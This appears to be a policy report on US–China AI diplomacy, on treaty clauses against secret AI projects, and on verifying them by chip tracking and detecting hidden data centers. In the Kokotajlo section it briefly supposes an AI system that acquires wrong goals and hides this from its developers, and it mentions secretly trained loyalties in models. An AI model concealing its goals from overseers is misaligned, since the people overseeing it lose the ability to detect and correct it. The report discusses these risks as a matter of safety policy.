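The draft limits so much that it leaves little room for a legal secret project. A hidden cluster above the 16-chip threshold would breach the agreement whatever its owner did with it. But the draft's council may be a weak point. In MIRI's summary, the council acts by consensus and approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's request. Unless the detailed procedures prevent it, either government could block an inspection of itself.

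A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, and to cooperate while the others made sure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. That is a lot to expect of a government that has just decided to leave, but a quick and easy exit would let a member use the agreement to slow its rivals, then leave with everything it needed to race. A conference would review the agreement every three years.

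MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It thinks that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could create the political will, and it sketches a path:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips at home and agree to share limited information.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, periodically disclose the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential systems, and tell each other about major training runs beforehand.
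3. They negotiate limits that each can verify and test the methods of verification together.
4. They turn the limits into a binding agreement, and other countries join.

Even these advocates of a halt would introduce openness before limits, but they would do it through voluntary disclosures, and they do not make a ban on secret projects the first step. Their second stage resembles Daley's reference case without the legal obligation. At that stage, a government could test whether its rival would give notice, and it could learn something useful if the rival refused.

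### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain on November 1, 2023. It warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It called for cooperation and for openness from developers, but set no limits and required no inspections.

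At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group made more detailed commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, but China did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, each promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below them.

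American and Chinese officials held their first formal AI dialogue in Geneva that same month. On November 16, 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru, the White House said the two had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest limit the two governments have set, but it covers only the decision itself, so militaries can still use AI to gather and sort the information that reaches the decision-maker. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems would be unrealistic, and suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle.

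Xiao and colleagues write that the two presidents agreed at the May 2026 summit in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Lim and Kok report that the presidents discussed the idea but did not formalize it.

On September 20, after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Calling it the first apparently leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. Making the dialogue part of trade consultations gives it regular meetings and attention from senior officials, but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs.

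President Donald Trump and Xi then met in Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that on September 26 both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) quotes the American trade representative as saying there were "no specific new AI developments", and Trump as saying he intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

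The channel still lacks most of the details it needs to be useful. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists questions for the November round: which incidents the governments must report, how fast, what information they must share, and what happens if one fails to report. It also calls for a shared definition of "major risk" and a say for other countries. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

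Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations to control the technology. Bessent said in an interview the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he applied the agreement to a "major military operation". The second wording might exclude a single drone, which the first would cover. Because the commitment is known mainly from an interview, there is no text to settle which wording applies.

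It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. On October 8 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to say when it would, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, still described it as set for that month. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit covers what the presidents agreed but mentions no result from a separate meeting of officials. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

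None of these declarations, summit statements or company promises contains a commitment not to run secret projects, so a government could honor all of them while training a frontier model in a hidden data center.

The results are modest compared with what outsiders had urged. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress recommended five steps. The two governments have agreed to the first, a direct line for urgent safety concerns, and partly taken the third, a working group with a date for its next meeting. They have not announced a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, or a joint presidential statement on slowing development. They also seem to have skipped the first item on MIRI's path, the promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and started on the second.

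### Those who expect little from talks

Skeptics have plenty of evidence. Bessent said on September 8 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US government announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the two governments could easily set up an incident channel but doubts they will use it well. He notes that private companies have no part in it and expects little change in the competition between the two countries.

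Experience with earlier hotlines supports his doubts. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A hotline only helps if someone answers, and an official who expects to be blamed for what they say may prefer not to pick up. Practice calls about minor incidents would be an easy way to find out whether the new line works.

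Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin makes the different criticism that an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That is a sensible next topic, though it leaves out models that are never released.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials favor safety talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, a reason that has little to do with reaching an agreement. This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be suspicious of them. Khrushchev had the same suspicion in 1955, when he rejected the Open Skies proposal as a gift to the intelligence services.

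The skeptics are right that talks have not slowed anyone down. Their case against giving notice is weaker, because notice was never meant to do that and both governments accepted it within a week of the American proposal.

### Unofficial talks

Experts from the two countries have kept talking when officials did not. Diplomats call such meetings Track II, because the participants are researchers, retired officers and others who cannot make commitments for a government. Since October 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security. The scientists' meetings that produced the IDAIS red lines are another example.

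Part of this work has been defining terms, and the Tsinghua–Brookings group has published three reports on them. The two governments cannot report a "loss of control" to each other until they agree on what it is. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different Chinese definitions of the phrase. The November agenda in the 玉渊谭天 post began with the same problem.

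Xiao Qian, who has taken part in these dialogues, reports that many experts on both sides share similar worries, whatever their politics. Participants have an interest in thinking that their meetings matter, and agreement among people who chose to attend is weak evidence of what generals or chief executives would accept. Such meetings also can't produce a trustworthy count of anyone's chips. Their advantage is that people can propose a bad idea without losing an election or a career. Sun proposes using Track II to work out which weapons besides nuclear ones should stay under human control, because the question is too sensitive for officials to take up first. Researchers could test the wording of a promise against secret projects in the same way, before any government had to defend it.

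## Writing the promise not to run secret projects

Two governments could sign a summit statement saying "We will not run secret AI projects" and mean very different things by it. One might have in mind only giant training runs at hidden sites, while the other means any laboratory its rival hasn't heard of. A drafter therefore has to settle which projects the promise covers, how large they must be, who is told about them and when, how military work is treated, and which secrets the parties may keep.

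### Which projects, and how large

Daley's system of advance declarations covers single training runs above an agreed size. A developer could avoid it by splitting one large run into ten small ones, and some dangerous projects involve hardly any training. A government with a stolen model could set thousands of copies to work on AI research, and all of that computation would count as inference rather than training. It seems better to count all the computation a project uses to develop AI over a year, including experiments and running models that do research.

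Drafters could set the limit in operations or in chips. Operations measure the work better, but only the owner can count them, while outsiders have some chance of counting chips. Using both makes sense if the two limits allow the same amount of computing. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed, as in the earlier examples, performs about 2.5 × 10^22 operations a year.

| Yearly limit (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in a year | Time that 10,000 H100s need |
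|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 40 | 1.5 days |
| 10^25 | 400 | 15 days |
| 10^26 | 4,000 | 146 days |
| 10^27 | 40,000 | 4 years |

If drafters set the limits at 10^25 operations and 1,000 chips, a project with 900 chips would stay under the visible limit on chips while doing more than twice the computation meant to trigger a declaration.

A low limit does less harm here than in a cap like the MIRI draft's, because a project that crosses it only has to fill in a form. Still, a limit of 40 chips would cover university laboratories, and their declarations could make the important ones harder to find. A limit of 10^26 operations looks too high, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less. A limit on the yearly total, including experiments, would still catch more than a limit on single runs.

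### Who hears, and how soon

A government could send its declaration to the other governments or to a joint secretariat, or it could publish it. Governments will probably prefer to tell as few people as possible. Publishing would let more people check the declaration, such as a supplier who notices that a site has ordered twice the cooling equipment it should need, but it would also reveal the sites' locations to saboteurs.

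The reporting deadline matters because large projects move quickly. A party with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days, so if reports were due within a month of starting, the model would often be finished before the party had to report it. Parties therefore have to declare a project before starting it. Requiring notice of every run would be impractical because researchers change their plans all the time, and the notices would reveal a lot about their strategy. One declaration per project, with regular updates, avoids most of these problems.

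### Military work

An exemption for military projects would ruin the promise, because a defense ministry could adopt any project it wanted to hide. Generals will object to a promise without an exemption. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

The promise can avoid the worst of that fight because it only needs to cover the data center where the army trained the model, not the software a drone carries. A party could declare a military project's existence, size and location but keep its purpose secret. The United States and the Soviet Union published agreed counts of their missile launchers in 1979, so declarations of this kind are possible, though satellites had already revealed most of this information.

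In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman is doubtful because he thinks China's system is poorly suited to disclosing military-linked work truthfully, and because each side would have to trust the other's rules on what is classified. Location is probably the hardest detail to get, since it tells the other side where to send spies and aim missiles.

### An illustrative clause

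The clause below is an example written for this report. No government has proposed it, and the numbers are there mainly to show how the parts fit together.

1. No party shall conduct, fund or knowingly allow a covered project that it has not declared to the other parties.
2. A covered project is work under common direction to develop general-purpose AI that uses more than 10^25 operations in any 12 months, or more than 400 H100-equivalents at any one time. Training, experiments and the running of AI systems that do AI research all count.
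3. A party shall declare a project at least 30 days before it passes either limit. The declaration shall name the organization responsible and state where the chips are, how many there are and how much computation the party expects. The party shall update it every three months.
4. These duties apply equally to military and intelligence projects, but a party may withhold their purpose.
5. No party need disclose model weights, code, training data or methods.
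6. No party shall use deliberate concealment measures to prevent others from detecting a covered project.
7. A party that declares an existing project within 90 days of signing shall face no penalty for having hidden it.
8. No party shall punish anyone for reporting an undeclared project in good faith to a body that the parties appoint.

Article 6 draws on the 1972 missile agreements. Article 7 is included because a government that already had a secret project when it signed would otherwise have good reason to keep hiding it.

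The weakest phrase is probably "common direction". A government could pay four companies to do a quarter of the work each, let them share results, and say that nobody directed the whole. "Knowingly allow" gives a government a reason not to look. A party could avoid the term "general-purpose" by describing its model as a specialist in code-breaking, even if the model learned from the same text as any chatbot.

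The word "operations" is imprecise because the count depends on the kind of arithmetic. An H100, for example, performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. "Deliberate" is also hard to apply, because a party that built a data center underground could say it was worried about bombs, and might be telling the truth.

Drafters can fix some of these problems by treating any organizations that share weights, code or unpublished results as one project, and by replacing "knowingly allow" with a duty to license everyone who owns more than 400 chips. But each fix requires a government to know more about its own companies, and also lengthens the clause, which gives the government's lawyers more wording to dispute.

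### The company version

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to make a similar promise. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he asks chief executives to declare that training AGI in secret may be impossible, that it would be unsafe and unethical if possible, and that they won't do it.

Kokotajlo estimates that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first appears inside a company and when the company announces it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to stretch that period, even as they use the system to automate their own research. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations, and decided it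 wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside a secret AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation."

If a system acquired the wrong goals, it might try to stop its developers from noticing, and a small group is especially likely to miss this kind of failure. If the system worked as intended, the same few people would control it. They could use it to take over the government, or start with something smaller, such as asking it how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made during the project.

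To make secrecy impossible without breaking a promise, Kokotajlo suggests that companies agree to:

- publish their best internal results on all the capabilities of interest, once their models reach certain benchmark scores
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they still use internally
- publish a safety case, keep it current and invite comments
- let employees criticize the safety case in public without clearing their words first.

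A state could comply with the illustrative clause by telling its rivals that a project exists in a certain building. Kokotajlo's measures would require companies to tell everyone what their models can do, which is far more useful for judging the danger. But his first measure takes effect when a model reaches a certain score, so a company could avoid disclosure by delaying the test.

Kokotajlo used to think that disclosure would help rivals, because he expected news of a breakthrough to make them race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will probably find out whether or not the American public does. The US government hid the Manhattan Project from Congress more successfully than from Stalin. Kokotajlo adds that a safety case contains little that would help anyone build a model faster, but he says he isn't confident in the argument.

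Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, observed that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Published results would weaken that motive, but not the others Lohn described, such as obtaining the thousands of undisclosed software vulnerabilities that the companies were holding. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for much tighter security because American laboratories are far from ready for state-backed spies and insiders are a serious risk. If so, secrecy currently keeps less from Beijing than companies might hope. The objection to disclosure seems weak for a project's existence and rough abilities, which usually become public within months, but much stronger for its methods.

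### Employees who report hidden work

A defecting institute director, not satellites, exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. An engineer who knows what a building is for can quickly resolve a question that outsiders might argue about for years.

Suppose each of n people on a secret project has a chance r of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)^n

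With r at 1%, a project of 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure, but a project of 30 has only a 26% chance. If legal protection raised r to 5%, the chance for the project of 30 would rise to 79%. Protection therefore matters most for the small, heavily automated projects that Kokotajlo worries about. The real chances are probably lower, because leaders of a secret project choose people they expect to keep quiet.

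Kokotajlo also thinks such leaders would bring in the White House early, partly to protect themselves. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one already involved would regard the whistleblower as a traitor and could help suppress or discredit the report. In that case, a reporting channel that ends in the president's office would be useless, so reports have to go elsewhere, such as to a court, a legislative committee or an international body.

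Since the promise is about whether a project exists, an employee would need to reveal only its existence and rough size. Companies could accept a rule protecting such disclosures more easily than a general right to publish their methods. Governments would still find Article 8 hard to accept, because it would let a citizen report a secret military project to a body that includes the country's main rival, an act most governments call espionage.

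A domestic law is more realistic. It could protect people who report to an independent inspector, who would then have to make sure the government corrected its declaration. Whistleblower protections are among the policies the AI Futures Project wants soon, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Such laws would probably work better in the United States than in China, and American negotiators might fairly complain that only American engineers would ever use them.

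### Four degrees of openness

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, asks for far more than a promise about whether secret projects exist. It is a fictional history in which the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team recommends its main scenario, Plan A, though Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Each government would have to see how the other's chips were being used, but the team considered four ways of treating the research itself.

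Under total research transparency, companies would train their models and run their experiments in special data centers, and would publish nearly all of their code, documentation and results. Anyone could rent time in these data centers to experiment on the latest models. The weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay inside the data centers, and customers' use of finished models would remain largely private.

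To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving these sites to about one megabyte a second and copy all of it to a public database. The limit alone isn't enough, since a one-terabyte model could be sent out at that rate in under 12 days. But because the data would be public, a thief would also have to hide the weights inside innocent-looking traffic. If 1% of the traffic could carry hidden data, the theft would take a little over three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates decades, which would require a bigger model or better filtering.

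Filtered transparency would put the researchers and their chips inside a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors. Reports could leave once both sides had approved them, perhaps with parts blacked out. The researchers could leave too, and the team expects most leaks of algorithms to come from what they remember.

Algorithmic security would close that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their contact with the outside. Finished weights could still go to the data centers that serve customers. The public and both governments would have to trust the auditors without being able to talk to them.

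The last option is a halt to large-scale research, much as in the MIRI draft. Nobody would develop new algorithms on large clusters, so inspectors would only need to check that the chips weren't being used for research.

The team guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. Some progress would not leak even under total transparency because it consists of enormous datasets, which are harder to pass on. The team calls these guesses very rough and would like security experts to make better ones.

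The percentages are easier to judge when converted to compute. If open projects become more efficient by a factor of g each year, and a leak of 67% gives a covert project 67% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale, then over three years the covert project becomes more efficient by a factor of g^(3 × 0.67).

| Option | Guessed leak | Covert project's gain in three years at 6-fold a year | The same at 1.5-fold a year |
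|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 37-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 12.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2.1-fold | 1.2-fold |

If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, total transparency would greatly help a covert project. If regulators had slowed that improvement to very little, the degree of transparency would hardly matter. Plan A relies on this, since it would restrict new algorithms and let most progress come from adding compute, which doesn't leak.

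### Why the team still prefers total transparency

The team thinks bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one member estimated around a 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and around a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then. Both figures come from the team's modeling and assume that the rest of the plan is in place, so they are weak evidence about the current world.

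Because of today's secrecy, regulators who want advice about the newest models have to ask the companies they regulate. Publication would let academics and rival companies check the safety arguments. It would also reduce the incentive to race. A company might research models whose reasoning nobody can read because it fears that a competitor is doing so, and would have less reason to if it could see that no competitor was. Outsiders could look for loyalties that a company or government had secretly trained into a model. Anyone cheating might outwit a small team of auditors, but would find it hard to predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in their records.

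On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR describes the limits it worked under when getting information from AI companies for a report on risk. METR had to justify each question in advance and couldn't ask anything as open-ended as how a company trains its models. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the answers. A friend of the evaluator compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" The evaluator would welcome total transparency but admits that companies would lose much of their intellectual property and the United States would lose a large part of its lead.

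### Open research and covert projects

Besides the main danger, shown in the table above, critics in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement warn that someone could apply newly published methods to models whose weights are already public. Another critic doubts that regulators could keep up, and imagines an American agency with 200 staff still exchanging emails about a suspicious Indian training method when companies elsewhere start copying it. The critic expects such regulation to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two. If that means halving progress on a logarithmic scale, a covert project would gain about sixfold in three years under total transparency and 1.5-fold under algorithmic security.

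*AI 2040* relies partly on publication to slow research, since companies can't profit much from a discovery that everyone shares. The field's history gives reason to doubt this, because Google researchers published the transformer design freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, has conceded that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" must come from regulation.

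*Additional Research for Plan A* replies that covert projects can copy algorithms but not chips, so tight control of chips would keep those projects small. It acknowledges that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had started to speed up its own development. Anyone who expects a late start should therefore be warier of total transparency.

### What Washington would refuse

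Friedman mainly objects that two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should be ahead. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably reject the deal for those reasons. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind America's, so the concession would be real. But a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Zvi agrees that terms acceptable to both may not exist yet, though he notes many agreements looked impossible until shortly before governments signed them.

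Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal because it is losing, but that doesn't explain why the United States would sign. The American government would have to fear its own companies' AI enough to give up much of its advantage, and as of December 2026 its officials talk mostly about keeping the lead.

Companies would object as well. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that forced publication would weaken property rights and discourage invention. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that it would discourage invention and calls this "a feature, not a bug", because the plan is meant to slow the search for new algorithms. That answer is consistent with the plan, but it won't reassure a company whose value depends on finding new algorithms. In the same discussion, a member of the team says that total transparency is "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A" and that looser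 versions would fit the plan.

### Restricting dangerous knowledge instead

One commenter on the announcement wants almost the opposite policy. If researchers can publish freely, someone may discover a method so efficient that a modest cluster could produce superhuman AI, which would make controls on large data centers useless. The commenter would make it a crime to spread advanced methods and require researchers to have security clearances. The United States and China would also place officials in each other's laboratories. The US government has restricted radar and nuclear knowledge for decades, so governments know how to control technical information.

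Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments learned of the efficient method, each could run it in secret, and neither could tell whether the other had. The restriction would keep the method from criminals and small laboratories, but the two governments, which are the most capable of cheating, would still have it. Kokotajlo worries that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he is open to them if there is the political will. The strength of the case for these limits depends on whether breakthroughs need large amounts of compute to work, and researchers disagree about that.

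### What the narrow promise gives up

A promise to reveal only that a project exists avoids much of this dispute. It doesn't require anyone to share algorithms, so companies can keep their methods secret, and anyone running a covert project learns almost nothing. Despite his criticism, Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations and lists reciprocal notifications among the measures worth having.

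A promise not to run secret projects also needs fewer procedures for settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would show governments everything but give them no procedure for deciding what to forbid, other than bargaining and threats between the two presidents. Kokotajlo answered that even this would improve on the present, and invited better ideas. The promise forbids only hiding projects, so the parties can put off deciding what else to forbid, although they would still have to settle accusations of cheating.

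In exchange, the parties give up most of what Kokotajlo wanted. A government could declare a project correctly and still use it to build something catastrophic, with the same few dozen people judging its safety. Outside scientists couldn't examine the model or check it for hidden loyalties. Companies would still have a reason to race for better algorithms, and other governments would know a project's size but not what it had produced.

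The illustrative clause also sends declarations only to the other parties, so Beijing could learn of a classified American project before most of Congress did. What Kokotajlo complained about in the Manhattan Project would then be official policy. Publishing each project's existence and the name of the organization behind it would fix this without revealing any methods.

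## Counting chips and looking for undeclared data centers

A government that promised to declare its large AI projects would give its rivals a list of sites and chips. Checking that the list is complete is mostly a matter of counting, in roughly this order:

1. Each party declares the chips and sites it already has.
2. Inspectors compare the total with records of production and sales.
3. They follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data center.
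4. They look for whatever is still missing.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can track all new chips, they only need to search for hidden ones when the agreement begins, because no more can be hidden afterwards. The opening declaration therefore matters more than any later one. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus more on supervising known chips than on finding unknown ones.

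### The opening count

A useful baseline declaration would give the location, owner and power supply of each site, and the number and type of chips there. It would also have to cover spares, broken chips and chips in transit. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately, since it requires access but no new technology. To make the job easier, they suggest tax breaks for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers. They also advise governments not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where inspectors would have trouble getting in.

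The comparison with production records is simple bookkeeping:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips known to be destroyed

Public information is already enough to identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. Of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' own books should be able to trace more. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, because a large company may keep its chips in a dozen countries.

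Even small errors matter, because 1% of the total is about 200,000 chips. Some mistakes will be innocent, such as when someone scraps a server without doing the paperwork. Inspectors could reduce these mistakes by recounting chips at a random selection of sites, but some chips would probably always remain unaccounted for.

Smuggling also makes sales records inaccurate, because the seller's records name a buyer who no longer has the chip. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice the responsible US agency's yearly budget for enforcing export controls. The current owner of a smuggled chip could correct the record by declaring it, but would be unlikely to do so if that meant losing the chip. An agreement would therefore need some amnesty for chips that China obtained in violation of American rules, which the US government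 would dislike granting.

### From factory to data center

New chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies make the fast memory that these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips.

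Inspectors in those factories could record each chip as it came off the line, then follow it through testing, packaging, shipping and installation. They would also have to count the defective chips and watch them being destroyed. If the tracking broke down, the parties could stop production until they fixed it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible for now, because the factories are too large and complicated. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and the fewer chips a dangerous project needs, the more such thefts matter.

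Future chips could help by reporting where they are. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. Owners might prefer this to visits, because it can reveal a chip's general area without giving its address. However, each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that more secure chips would take two to five years to design and become common enough to be useful.

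Controlling the chip supply chain looks harder politically than technically. Astral Codex Ten calls establishing control over new chips "easy" because the factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes." That seems too optimistic about Taiwan, which would have to let Chinese inspectors into its most valuable factories while Beijing claims the island. Inspectors from other countries might be more acceptable. Koopmanschap and Barten find tracking technically feasible but leave questions of sovereignty out of their analysis.

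### Why follow chips instead of buildings?

Someone looking for a secret AI project could search for its data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. Scher and Thiergart would search for data centers and track chips, but they rely more on tracking chips.

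Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors would reliably notice the data centers that matter. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, which is hard to overlook. One with 5,000 needs about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes, and they expect that a government could hide it if it already had the chips. The search gets harder each year as energy efficiency improves. They estimate that computation per watt increases about 1.6-fold a year, so after three years the work of a 130-megawatt site would need only about 32 megawatts.

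AI chips are also more relevant to the agreement than data centers in general. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of the power used by data centers went to ordinary computing, such as websites and business records, though AI's share has probably grown since. Inspectors who could visit every medium-sized data center would mostly find buildings without any AI chips, including some that run a government's classified networks. Governments would resist these visits, which would reveal little about AI.

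The narrow supply chain supports the same choice. There are fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors can watch them all, but no one can watch every warehouse in China and the United States.

This argument is convincing for new chips but much weaker for the millions already sold, so Scher and colleagues give their draft agreement a separate appendix on locating existing chips. A tracking system also covers only the kinds of chip the parties list. If developers learned to do serious AI work on large numbers of gaming cards, inspectors would have to either ignore the cards or monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone who gathered enough cards to do this.

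### Chinese chips and scattered training

China's own chip industry reduces the advantage of concentrated production. American manufacturers' records don't cover Huawei's chips, so Beijing would have to open Chinese factories as well as data centers. The industry is small, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, a number the article calls very aggressive, they would have only about 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia made that year.

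Inspectors can't dismiss the 4%, even though it matters little for judging which country is ahead. If each of those two million chips had only a tenth of the power of an H100, together they would equal 200,000 H100s, enough for several large secret projects. The smaller industry therefore needs as careful a count as the larger one, and inspectors would need one of the two governments they are checking to let them in.

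The other difficulty is that developers no longer need to put all their chips in one place. In ordinary training, every chip works on the same version of the model and constantly exchanges updates with the others, so developers want the chips close together. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy for a while and then combines its changes with those of the other sites. Simulations in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* suggest that this usually adds little to the total computation, unless the sites are very small and poorly connected. Nobody has published the size of the penalty at the scale of a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart observe that even a 30% penalty wouldn't stop a government determined to cheat.

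Spreading chips across more sites also gives inspectors more chances to discover the cheating. If they have a 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and each chance is independent, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With 100 sites, a 3% chance at each gives 95%. Finding one site may be enough, since its staff, suppliers and network connections could lead investigators to the others. But the chances won't be fully independent, because a method that can't detect one small site may well miss all the others like it.

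### What could reveal a missing data center

A data center's size largely determines which evidence is useful for finding it. The table below uses Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of sites that nobody has tried to conceal. The table's power figures assume about 1.3 kilowatts per H100. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives this as each chip's share of a whole server's rated power. Cooling can add 30% or more to that.

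| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | What satellites can show | Data centers of at least that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A very large building with heavy cooling equipment | Few enough to check individually |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling equipment too large for an ordinary building of that size | Hundreds, perhaps more than 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Equipment much like a hospital's or hotel's | Thousands, up to about 30,000 |
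| 100 | 0.13 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Satellites are useful because they can photograph a site without anyone's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small and intelligence agencies have better images, so the true detection limit may be lower, but deliberate concealment would raise it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

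Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites if the utility cooperates. With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Most businesses also use far less power at night. In a sample of buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% used power nearly as steadily as a computer cluster, so inspectors could start with a fairly short list.

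Utilities have looked for hidden electricity use before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at as many as 4,000 sites. Each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s would. To find the theft, the utility compared the power flowing into its local lines with what its customers' meters recorded, and it eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

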